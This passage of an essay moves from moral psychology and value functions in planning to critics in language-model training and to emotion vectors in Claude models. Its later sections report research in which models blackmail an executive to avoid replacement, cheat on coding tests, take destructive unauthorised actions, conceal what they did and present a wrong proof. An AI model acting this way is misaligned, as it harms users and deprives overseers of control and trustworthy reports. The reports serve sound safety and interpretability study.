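None of the 67 CNI studies that Gawronski and Ng reviewed tested patients with vmPFC damage. In the 2007 experiment, the patients refused every unjustified harm, such as abandoning a baby for convenience. Process dissociation would give people who refuse every such harm a *D* of 1, so it would attribute the patients' extra utilitarian responses entirely to greater concern for outcomes. But nearly everyone refuses to abandon the baby, so these cases could not have revealed a moderate loss of aversion to harm. A fair test would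 need milder cases, in which healthy people sometimes accept an unjustified harm.

### Callousness and concern for others

Without that test, the best clues come from healthy people who differ in personality. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 students 14 sacrificial dilemmas and three questionnaires. One questionnaire measured psychopathic traits such as callousness and thrill-seeking, with items like "I like to see fist-fights". The other two measured how manipulative the students were and how meaningless they found life.

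Students were more willing to sacrifice someone to save others if they scored higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.38), manipulativeness (0.35) or a sense that life is meaningless (0.21). The strongest of these correlations corresponds to about 14% of the variation between students, and most students with high scores did not favour the sacrifices overall. Even so, Bartels and Pizarro warned that researchers who treat the utilitarian response as correct would have to count callous people among the best moral judges.

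Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* describes a later experiment that found the same link and then measured the two tendencies separately. People with these traits had a weaker deontological tendency but not a stronger utilitarian one. Gawronski and Ng combined the CNI studies of psychopathy and found that psychopathy correlated at −0.45 with sensitivity to norms, −0.16 with the preference for inaction and −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences. People high in psychopathy therefore resemble Ben much more than Ana, and they seem to care slightly less than others about the greater good.

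A utilitarian is also supposed to count everyone's welfare equally. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) found in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* that people who gave more utilitarian responses identified less with humanity as a whole and were more lenient about clear wrongdoing. They showed no greater altruistic concern, even after the researchers controlled for antisocial tendencies.

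*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane et al., 2018) concludes that utilitarian thinking has two separate dimensions, instrumental harm (accepting harm for a greater good) and impartial beneficence (caring equally about everyone's welfare). It supports the distinction with studies of people who had given a kidney to a stranger. These donors had unusually large right amygdalae and were better than other people at recognising fear, whereas studies of psychopathy have found smaller amygdalae and poorer recognition of fear. If that pattern is general, the people who do most for strangers have stronger emotional responses to others than most people do.

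Patients with vmPFC damage have impaired empathy and give less to strangers, so they seem closer to the callous pattern than to the kidney donors. *Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that the patients are more willing to endorse a sacrifice when they would benefit from it, though ordinary people are too.

However, people's stated concern for everyone is not a good measure of how they answer dilemmas either. Across the CNI studies, impartial beneficence (saying that one cares about everyone equally) had no significant link with sensitivity to consequences (the tendency to choose the action with the best total outcome).

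Some people seem to reach the utilitarian response by reasoning. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures*, ran eight studies using questionnaires, performance tests and measures of brain anatomy. People who reasoned better, or were more inclined to reason, preferred utilitarian solutions more, and this was unrelated to how much they cared about harm. This is good evidence that not all utilitarian responses come from callousness.

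But reasoning may also strengthen people's attachment to moral rules. In the combined CNI results, people who reflected more were slightly more sensitive to both consequences (correlation 0.08) and norms (correlation 0.12). *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* is one source of the result for norms. In its three experiments, people told to think about reasons were more sensitive to norms than people told to go by intuition, regardless of how long they took.

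Nobody suggests that the damage improved the patients' reasoning, so better reasoning can't explain why they accept more sacrifices. Greene can still say that ordinary reasoning determines their judgements more often when less emotion counteracts it.

A loss of sensitivity to norms might also do harm outside the laboratory. In two experiments that Gawronski and Ng describe, people predicted 70 coin tosses and reported their own success, which let them lie. People less sensitive to norms were more dishonest, whether the money they earned went to themselves or to charity. Sensitivity to consequences did not predict lying for charity, although it might have if people had lied to do more good.

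### The argument against trusting the alarm

Evidence about who gives an answer can't show whether the answer is right, as Bartels and Pizarro acknowledge. A man who hates his neighbour may still be right to report him for a crime. The philosopher Peter Singer, in 2005, and Greene, in 2014, argued more directly that people should distrust their reluctance to push the stranger. In simplified form, the argument is:

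1. People refuse to push the stranger mainly because of a quick emotional alarm.
2. Such alarms are reliable only for the kinds of problem that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared them for.
3. The footbridge case, like many modern moral problems, is not of that kind.
4. People should therefore give the alarm little weight here and reason about the consequences instead.

Singer argued that our ancestors could kill each other by pushing or hitting but not by throwing a railway switch, so we may have evolved to recoil only from pushing and hitting. Greene compared such emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary photographs but not for unusual ones.

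Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replied that arguments like this face a dilemma. If they rely on the intuition being emotional or evolved, they don't show that it is mistaken, because the hiker's fear of the grizzly bear is also emotional and evolved, and it is sensible. If they rely instead on the claim that the intuition responds to something morally irrelevant, such as whether a death involves pushing, the neuroscience is unnecessary. We can learn that pushing makes a difference to people's judgements by asking them about different cases, and only a moral argument can show that it shouldn't.

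I think Berker is right that brain scans can't supply the moral premise. Greene's appeal to unfamiliar problems avoids part of the objection, because it concerns when an emotional response is likely to be accurate. But to support it, researchers would need to know how often that response has been right or wrong about different kinds of problem. The patients' answers can't show this, and support only the first premise, that emotion contributes to the refusal.

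The third premise is also doubtful. Killing someone by pushing him off a high place is a familiar kind of wrong, and only the certainty that it will save five other people is unfamiliar. In four experiments reviewed by Gawronski and Ng, people became less sensitive to consequences when told that an outcome "might" happen rather than that it "will". Some people may refuse to push because they don't believe that a man's body would stop a trolley.

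Someone who accepts the argument doesn't have to think the patients are better moral judges. The patients are also lenient about attempted murder, a familiar kind of wrong for which an alarm should be useful. Singer and Greene can say that the damage weakens the alarm both where it helps and where it misleads. But they would then need another way to show that the patients' answer to the footbridge case is an improvement, because the patients would give it whether or not the alarm was misleading.

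### Railton's defence of intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton rejects the picture of emotion as a set of simple alarms. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, draws on neuroscience that treats the affective system as a flexible learner. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The affective system learns from experience and revises its evaluations as evidence comes in.
2. A system of this kind can detect real features of a situation that the person can't put into words.
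3. A moral intuition can therefore be evidence about what to do, even when the person has no reason to offer for it.

The reluctance to push might be an example. Gawronski and Ng report that people often judge someone more trustworthy for refusing to sacrifice others, though some studies conflict with this. Perhaps we have learned that a person who can calmly push a stranger to his death is dangerous. That would be useful to know about people, but it wouldn't settle whether pushing is right in this case.

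Greene (2017) agrees that moral intuitions depend on learning but thinks they may also reflect its limits. On his view, what feels like "the voice of duty or virtue" may come from a system with limited computing capacity. A card player may still like deck B after learning that it loses money. Similarly, a person who has learned that pushing people off high places is terrible may still feel this in the rare case where it would save five lives.

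*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* also objects that a sophisticated learning process doesn't by itself entitle philosophers to rely on its results. They still need a reason to think a particular intuition is trustworthy. This seems right to me, because how well a system learns depends on the feedback it gets. Card players see every win and loss, but hardly anyone has sacrificed one person to save five, and someone who had would still not be told whether it was right.

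Railton's view has to explain why the patients still share many moral judgements with other people, despite weak emotional responses. He could say that they learned these judgements before they were injured. The people whose brain damage dates from childhood were more likely than others to approve of selfish rule-breaking, which supports this explanation. But if moral judgements can outlast the emotional responses through which people learned them, healthy adults may also need those responses less for everyday moral judgements than Railton's account suggests.

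### Whether a moral agent needs emotion

Sentimentalists go further than Railton by holding that moral judgement is grounded in emotion. Hume is their best-known predecessor. In *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, Mackenzie (2010) is sympathetic to the related claim that emotions are crucial to moral agency, meaning the ability to act as a morally responsible person. Mackenzie thinks that philosophers and psychologists in the tradition of Kant and Kohlberg have overrated principled reflection and tended to treat emotions as mere feelings. Elliot, who did very well in the interview based on Kohlberg's work, is a good example for this side.

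Gerrans and Kennett (2010), in *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency*, argue that both sentimentalists and dual-process theorists overlook an agent's need for memory and imagination. To decide whether to keep a promise, for example, a person has to recall making it and picture what would follow from breaking it. Philosophers call this ability to put oneself into one's own past and possible futures "mental time travel". On this view, a quick emotional response and a calculation of outcomes are not enough for agency, even together, because neither requires someone to see themselves as the same person over time.

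Gerrans and Kennett pose a dilemma for sentimentalists, based on people who have lost some of this ability. If the right emotional responses are enough for moral judgement, these people can still make moral judgements. Sentimentalists must then either call them moral agents, despite how much they have lost, or admit that someone can make a moral judgement without being a moral agent.

*Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* (2019) replies that the second option is acceptable, because it is implausible that moral judgement requires moral agency. Elliot's case makes this reply attractive. Although Elliot ran his own life badly, he seemed to be making an ordinary moral judgement when he said that a psychiatrist had been wrong to refuse a patient. Someone who accepts the reply can still agree with Gerrans and Kennett about what it takes to be an agent.

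Patients like Elliot can't show whether emotion or mental time travel matters more to agency, since they may have lost some of each. Patients with hippocampal damage are more useful because, despite poor memory and imagination, they often refuse to harm others and feel strong emotion when they do so. A sentimentalist can count those refusals as real moral judgements but has to admit that strong emotion doesn't help the patients picture what would happen if they refused. Gerrans and Kennett have to hold that a person who is horrified at the thought of killing a stranger, and refuses to do it, still lacks part of what makes someone a moral agent. That is plausible if agency means directing a life over many years, but much less plausible if it means being responsible for what one does now.

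## Why planning needs a fast estimate of value

Gerrans and Kennett think that a person deciding whether to keep a promise has to imagine the consequences of breaking it. Imagining the next hour is easy, but every consequence leads to further choices, so the possibilities soon multiply. With ten options at each of eight steps, there are 10^8, or 100 million, paths. Someone who considered one path a second, day and night, would need more than three years to consider them all.

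Stopping after two steps leaves only 100 paths. But much of what makes a decision good or bad may come after the second step, so the planner needs to estimate how good each of the 100 end points is. AI researchers call a rule that does this a value function. It estimates how much future reward to expect from a given state.

A planner that looks *d* steps ahead can then score each path like this:

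value of a path = *r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + γ^(*d* − 1) × *r*<sub>*d*</sub> + γ^*d* × *V*(*s*<sub>*d*</sub>)

Each *r* is the reward at one step, *s*<sub>*d*</sub> is the state where the search stops, and *V* is the estimated value of that state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a school leaver can either work in a factory or go to college, and will face a second choice a year later. He looks two years ahead, with γ at 0.9. The amounts are in thousands of dollars, and "later earnings" means what he would actually earn later.

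| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Later earnings | Score, two years only | Score, good estimate | Score, stale estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, day shift | 30 | 30 | 200 | 57 | 219 | 292 |
| Factory, night shift | 30 | 36 | 180 | 62 | 208 | 281 |
| College, part-time job | 0 | 10 | 300 | 9 | 252 | 252 |
| College, no job | 0 | 0 | 320 | 0 | 259 | 259 |

He does the arithmetic correctly in all three cases but chooses differently in each. If he counts only the first two years, he chooses the factory and the night shift. If he has good estimates of his later earnings, he goes to college instead of taking a job. The stale estimates were right before the factory began replacing its workers with machines, but they now put later earnings there 90 too high. If he uses them, he chooses the day shift and ends up about $40,000 worse off than he could have been.

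He could depend less on the estimate by looking further ahead. An error of 90 in the estimate changes a path's score by 73 if the search stops after two years, and by 11 if it stops after 20. But with two options a year, looking 20 years ahead means comparing about a million paths.

A search that reached the end of every path would not need *V*, but it would still need the rewards. Someone who did not care about money or anything else the paths led to would have no rewards to add up, which is close to Hume's view of an agent without passions. Patients with vmPFC damage still enjoy winning but are bad at revising learned values, so they seem to keep more of their response to rewards than of their ability to estimate value.

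### Plans that end in habits

People seem to both plan and rely on stored values. Psychologists call planning model-based control, because it uses a mental model of what leads to what, and call the use of stored values model-free control. A model-free system keeps a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every outcome, like the learning rule for deck B. Using a stored value takes almost no effort, but the value doesn't include the reason the action was good, so it stays the same until new outcomes arrive. This may be why someone who has eaten their fill sometimes keeps working for food.

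Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses either planning or stored values, depending on which is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of a few experiences, so it should control new tasks. Stored values become accurate with practice and should then take over. This would explain why practised actions turn into habits, though *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes that change as not yet fully understood.

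In that theory, one system or the other makes the choice. The formula above suggests that a person could instead plan a few steps and use stored values for the rest. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues reported in 2016 that people did this in a three-step task and planned fewer steps under time pressure.

*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) combines planning and habit differently. It treats a habit as a sequence of actions that the planner selects as a single unit, as when someone decides to drive to work without choosing each turn. If a person had ten such sequences of four steps each, an eight-step plan would require only 100 comparisons. This saves effort without estimating value at the end of the plan, but a person halfway through a sequence may miss a reason to change course.

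### Refusing to look past a loss

Another way to shorten a search is to abandon a path as soon as something bad happens on it. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people do this. In the experiment, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen, using two keys to choose between two possible moves from each box. Every move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to make between two and eight moves, so there were up to 256 possible sequences. In half the rounds, they had to commit to the whole sequence before moving.

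The largest win was 140, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. In the group with losses of 140, there was always an equally good route that avoided them, so people could ignore everything beyond a large loss and still find a best route. In the other groups, ignoring it could lead to a worse choice. For example, a path that loses 70 and then wins 140 gains 70 overall, but someone who stops evaluating it at the loss scores it as −70.

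Huys and colleagues compared several mathematical models of the volunteers' choices. A model that searched every path to the end predicted 77% of the choices. The best model, which included a separate probability of abandoning the search after a large loss, predicted 91%. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, that probability was higher than the probability of stopping elsewhere. The probability of stopping after a large loss was no lower in the groups where stopping cost money, so the researchers concluded that this "pruning" is a reflex.

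Ordinary dislike of losses doesn't explain the result. Someone who stops planning at a loss of 100 values the path at −100. Someone who also counted the win of 140 that follows would have to weigh the loss 2.4 times as heavily as the win to value the path that low, and the volunteers weighed losses only about 1.4 times as heavily as gains. They could also overcome the reflex to stop at a loss in small problems. With three moves to plan, they accepted a loss of 70 to reach the win that followed, but they tended to miss the same three-move route when it came at the end of a five-move problem.

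This evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe where a person stopped thinking. But it suggests that a quick negative signal makes planning manageable, and that people don't adjust the signal much when it starts to cost them money.

Huys and colleagues also tested whether stored values took the place of the abandoned branches, as Keramati's theory would suggest, but including stored values did not improve the predictions. This may be because the stored value of a box took no account of how many moves were left, so it was a poor guide to what the rest of a path was worth. Stored values still affected the volunteers. One box often led to the largest win, and people went to it about 40% of the time on their last move, when they could no longer collect that win. That move lost 20, while the other key would have won 20.

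Researchers have not yet tested how people choose when the pruning reflex is removed. Dayan and Huys proposed that the reflex depends on serotonin, a chemical messenger. If so, people with less serotonin would prune less and choose more options that turn out badly. Volunteers with more symptoms of mild depression pruned more after large losses. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* included no chemical measurements, so it could not show whether serotonin was involved.

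### Learned values in moral dilemmas

Molly Crockett applied these ideas to sacrificial dilemmas in *Models of morality* (2013), and Fiery Cushman made a similar proposal the same year. In the footbridge dilemma, where pushing one person to their death would save five, a model-based system compares one death with five. A model-free system values an action by how it has turned out in the past, and pushing a person, unlike pushing a door, has usually turned out badly. Few people have experience with railway switches, so a model-free system gives them little reason not to flip one. In Cushman's version, one system assigns value to outcomes and the other to actions.

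This explains how someone can believe that pushing the stranger would save lives and still feel that it is wrong, because the stored value of pushing does not take the five people into account. It explains the patients with vmPFC damage less well. In the experiment where people ate their fill of one food, these patients kept choosing the action that earned it. That looks like too much reliance on stored values, which should make them more reluctant to push the stranger, but they are more willing to.

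Crockett's account has a possible answer because it includes a third, Pavlovian system that produces automatic withdrawal from unpleasant things. The damage might weaken this withdrawal while leaving learned habits intact. But then the patients' answers would be evidence about the Pavlovian system, not about the contrast between planning and habit.

### Sutskever's patient

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, used the case of a brain-damaged patient to make an argument about AI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after "a stroke or an accident". The man spoke well and passed tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

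When Patel asked what the machine learning equivalent of emotion would be, Sutskever answered that it "should be some kind of a value function thing". He gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong, without playing the game to the end. Someone who gives up on a line of proof after a thousand steps can also learn right away not to start down it next time. He thought evolution might have built emotions into the human value function, and that they work in so many situations because they are simple. His example of a failure was hunger, which is a stale estimate in the formula's terms and misleads people when food is plentiful.

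Sutskever didn't name the patient, but the story resembles Elliot's, with some changes. Elliot had a tumour and then surgery. In the published accounts, he took two hours to get ready in the morning and deliberated at length over restaurants, so the detail about socks may be a condensed version. The good test results and the financial ruin are accurate. The claim that he felt nothing is too strong, since Elliot said only that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. The claim that he was bad at making "any decisions at all" is also inaccurate, because he started a business and remarried, both against advice.

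Elliot's brain damage also extended well beyond the vmPFC, so his case can't show what happens to someone who loses only emotion.

A missing value function would fit both of Elliot's mistakes. Without *V*, a planner must either search a very long way, as Elliot did with restaurants, or stop early and ignore what comes later, as he may have done with the business. But we can't use this explanation, or Damasio's, to predict when each mistake will occur.

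Emotions also carry more information than a value function. If meeting a bear and meeting a thief are equally bad, a value function would give them the same number, but fear of the bear and anger at the thief prepare a person to act differently.

Later in the interview, Sutskever conceded that a value function isn't strictly necessary, because the same results are possible without one, "just more slowly". He was discussing how AI systems learn, and he considered their poor ability to generalise a more basic problem. His claim is plausible for a machine that can attempt a task a million times, but less reassuring for a person choosing a business partner, who may not be able to try again. It also applies only to the value function, since an agent without rewards would have nothing to learn from.

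### Training language models without a value function

Language models provide a cleaner test than Elliot, because researchers can train the same model with and without a learned value function. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. PPO, a common method, also trains a second network called the critic, a value function that estimates the chance of success from each point in an unfinished answer.

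GRPO, the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer's score with the others:

credit = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every word in an answer receives the same credit, so in a wrong answer with ten good steps and one mistake, the good steps are penalized as much as the mistake.

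A good critic can locate the step where a solution goes wrong. In an example from *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a critic gave a half-finished solution a 0.6 chance of success. The model then wrongly dismissed a valid answer, and the critic's next estimate fell to 0.1, which identified that step as the mistake.

But a bad critic can be much worse than none. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model by testing the resulting models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

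| Training method | Learned value function? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Yes | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | Yes | 11 |
| GRPO | No | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved method without a critic | No | 50 |
| VAPO | Yes | 60 |

Plain PPO failed partly because its critic began as a copy of a network that had learned to score only finished answers, so it misjudged unfinished ones. PPO's usual settings made this worse. About a hundred words before the end of an answer, the final grade had only roughly 0.6% of its original weight, so the critic was learning almost entirely from its own estimates. VAPO first trains the critic on complete answers, and it keeps the final grade at full weight when updating the critic.

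VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO can't be attributed to its critic alone, because VAPO included other changes. It scored 54 without one of them, training the model to imitate its own correct answers. The collapse of plain PPO is clearer evidence, and it matches the school leaver's problem with stale estimates.

These experiments remove only part of the evaluation. GRPO still uses rewards, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. Developers discard the critic after training, so a finished model works without one whichever method produced it. Elliot's injury, by contrast, came after 35 years of learning and affected the choices he made afterwards. If a finished language model has anything like a quick evaluation of its options, it must be in the model's own network.

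### What a critic was worth in 2026

Sutskever observed that value functions did not "play a very prominent role" in current practice. Patel mentioned DeepSeek's worry that the value of a half-finished solution may be too hard to learn, and Sutskever replied that deep learning could learn it. Research since then partly supports both views.

Shan and colleagues found that critics which give their estimate immediately became no more accurate as they grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Across six mathematics tests, a model trained with such a critic averaged 50.39%, compared with 50.22% for GRPO. Letting the critic reason in words before giving its estimate raised the average to 51.90%, but each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO. They suggest that judging an unfinished proof can require a long chain of steps, which a single pass through a network can't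 carry out. If so, some good estimates of value need deliberation.

Knowing a lot about mathematics was also not enough to estimate the chance of success well. Although GPT-5 is a much stronger model, its estimates had an average squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a small critic trained for the purpose. The value of a half-finished solution depends on who will finish it, just as a grandmaster may win from a chess position that a beginner would lose.

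Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) made fast critics more reliable in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They found that ordinary critics could predict scores outside the possible range, such as above 1 when the maximum was 1. Critics that learned partly from their own predictions could also look almost perfectly accurate by the usual measure while training remained unstable. Limiting predictions to the possible range and training critics on actual results helped. With the same total number of answers, the improved method matched or beat one without a critic while using one answer per question instead of 16.

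Critics have been most useful for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix real software bugs. It solved 23.0% of them before training, 27.0% after training with an improved GRPO and 29.8% after training with their method, which has a critic. Z.ai used the method to train GLM-5.2, a large open model, and SemiAnalysis lists it for GLM-5.3 too. The quality of the critic matters. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without its pretrained critic, which is not public, and this version beat GRPO on agent tasks but lost to it on reasoning problems.

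A critic can't correct a bad grader, because it learns to predict whatever the grader rewards. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 cheated on coding tasks during training more often than its predecessor, for example by fetching solutions from the internet. Its developers had to add a separate filter to block this.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough comparison, covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Which method did better depended largely on how many attempts the model made before each update. For agents working at a computer's command line, PPO, which uses a critic, led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts also matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the compute. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with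 18–29% less compute. The results for these agents come from a single training run of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The critic was harder to replace in longer tasks. On a simulated pendulum task lasting five moves, GRPO used only four attempts per update to beat a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. When the task lasted 200 moves, GRPO needed 65,536 attempts. This supports Sutskever's claim that an agent can learn without a critic, "just more slowly", but it also suggests the delay can be very long when many decisions lead to a single result at the end, as they often do in a career or a marriage.

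## Raising and lowering emotion representations in language models

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are one place to look for quick evaluation in a trained language model. Researchers can measure such vectors while a model works, and raise or lower them to see what changes, more precisely than they can do anything similar with people.

### Finding 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 very short stories, on 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activity and calculated:

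emotion vector = average activity during stories about this emotion − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction cancels what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity that emotionally neutral text produced.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol for pain and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and left the rest of the cheerful message unchanged, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later stages of processing. The vector evidently reflected the danger rather than the user's mood. This is close to affect-like evaluation, since the signal marks a situation as bad before the model writes any of its answer.

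The same vectors also represent the emotions of users and fictional characters, so it is unclear whose evaluation they reflect. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that the vectors may encode beliefs about how someone feels, or help the model play a part, without working like pleasure or displeasure. Either way, they could affect what the model chooses.

### Which activities the model prefers

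To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

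The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to the words that described half the activities, leaving the other half unchanged. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tested, the more strongly a vector had correlated with high scores before steering, the more it raised scores when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

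In chess, a player with a lead of *d* rating points should win this share of games:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If the same scale applies here, the model would choose an activity 77% of the time instead of 50% with the "blissful" vector, and 15% of the time with "hostile". But the defrauding activity is 791 points below formatting data, so the 212-point boost from "blissful" would still leave it far behind. The vectors seem to change close choices more easily than strong preferences.

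Adding "hostile" to the description of an activity might change how the model interprets the activity, as well as how much it favours it. The model also gave only one-letter answers about hypothetical activities, which are weak evidence of how it would act.

### Blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the conduct of an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 by having it play Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from the company's emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The version that Anthropic released rarely does this.

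Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives a blackmail rate of 72% for steering towards "desperate". Steering away from "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

The same two vectors affected cheating on programming tasks whose requirements could not be met honestly. Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and subsided once a trick passed the tests. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from 5% to 70%. Steering towards "calm" lowered it.

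The emotion did not always show in the text. Lowering "calm" made the model cheat more, with outbursts in capital letters. Raising "desperate" increased cheating by the same amount, but the model's reasoning was sometimes orderly and composed. Hume similarly argued that calm passions can steer people without visible agitation.

The result for "nervous" is the most relevant to losing a warning signal. When the researchers turned this vector down, the model blackmailed more often, as though it had lost its hesitation. Damasio would expect something like this, but the experiment doesn't show that the model had stopped being nervous in any sense. Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector might have pushed the model past neutral into boldness.

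Whether an emotion is pleasant does not predict its effect. Williams notes that steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, and that the researchers never steered along the general pleasant-to-unpleasant direction in their vectors. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair. This was a bad choice even for the purpose of the blackmail, because it gave up the model's leverage.

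### Peaceful vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describes an experiment that seems to contradict the result for "calm". Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as overwriting a colleague's work, deleting files nobody had asked it to delete, or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. The researchers cut each record just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue from there. When the model reasoned first, it was generally less likely to do the damage.

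They then steered the model with emotion vectors and with persona vectors, which represent character traits.

| Vectors | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| "Peaceful", "relaxed" | Less | More |
| "Frustration", "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| "Perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared in records of the model working without steering. The steps before a destructive action had more activity along the positive emotion vectors, and less along the negative ones, than similar moments when the model paused to think. This makes it less likely that steering created the effect by pushing the model into an unnatural state.

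However, Anthropic measured each effect as the rate when adding a vector minus the rate when subtracting it. We can't tell from this difference whether adding "paranoia" made the model safer or subtracting it made the model more dangerous. Only the second effect would resemble losing a warning signal.

Anthropic found the effect of the emotion vectors somewhat unexpected. Its explanation is that positive emotion vectors push the model to act now, while negative ones push it to stop and think, much as people in a low mood ruminate and feel less able to act. This explanation fits the coding sessions but not the earlier experiments, where the "desperate" vector, which is also negative, pushed Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail and cheating.

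The conflict probably comes from sorting emotions into pleasant and unpleasant. "Nervous" and "paranoia" both imply that something could go wrong, and both seem to make a model more cautious. "Desperate" implies that ordinary methods have failed, which makes an extreme step more likely. Calm may therefore help a model under threat but harm one that is already too confident to check what it is doing. This explanation came after the results, and the experiments used different models and different tasks. Steering one model with the same vectors in both tasks would test the explanation.

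Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The model's internal activity indicates that it recognises these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Similarly, three of the Iowa patients kept choosing the bad decks after working out which ones were bad.

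### Emotions or situations

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes instead that the vectors track situations rather than emotions. People often use desperate language when they write about being trapped, so a model that represents "few options left" will show activity along the "desperate" vector even if nothing in it works like an emotion. The model then continues in the way that is typical of that situation in its training text. On this account, steering with an emotion vector works only to the extent that the emotion and the situation usually occur together.

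"Paranoia" and "perfectionist" had the same effect on Mythos Preview, although one is an emotion and the other a character trait. Peiris argues that both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

Another comes from Mythos Preview's attempt to prove something that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts and dropped when the model settled on a trivial trick. It rose again when the model briefly doubted the trick, then gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds satisfaction at a wrong answer hard to explain as an emotion. But people's feelings also depend on how they think their work is going, and they can feel satisfied with a proof that later turns out to be wrong, so the episode fits both accounts.

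Peiris similarly argues that if desperation had caused Sonnet 4.5 to cheat, increasing it should have made the text visibly desperate. This objection is weak because a desperate person can plan a fraud calmly.

Peiris proposes a test that is more useful than these arguments, which is to measure the emotion vectors in two other episodes where Mythos Preview hid something it had done. Anthropic studied these episodes with a different tool, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many separate features. Features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active, but Anthropic did not report measurements of the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors are flat while the concealment features are strongly active, they don't capture something that matters for the model's conduct. If they rise and fall with the concealment features, the emotional account holds up.

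For the cheating episodes, Peiris suggests the reverse check of finding features related to cheating and seeing when they become active. If they activate before the "desperate" vector rises, or at the same moment, desperation may accompany the cheating without causing it.

A flat reading during concealment would matter to anyone hoping to detect misconduct by watching emotion vectors. But "desperate" could still have contributed to the blackmail, because different kinds of misconduct can have different causes. Peiris accepts that correctly describing what drives the model would take further experiments that change its activity.

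Even if Peiris is right, the vectors might still reflect affect-like evaluation, which doesn't have to be an emotion. For example, they might represent that there is no good way out, which marks the situation as bad. But they might instead represent only a fact, such as that someone is watching. We can't tell from the experiments so far which of these the vectors mostly represent.

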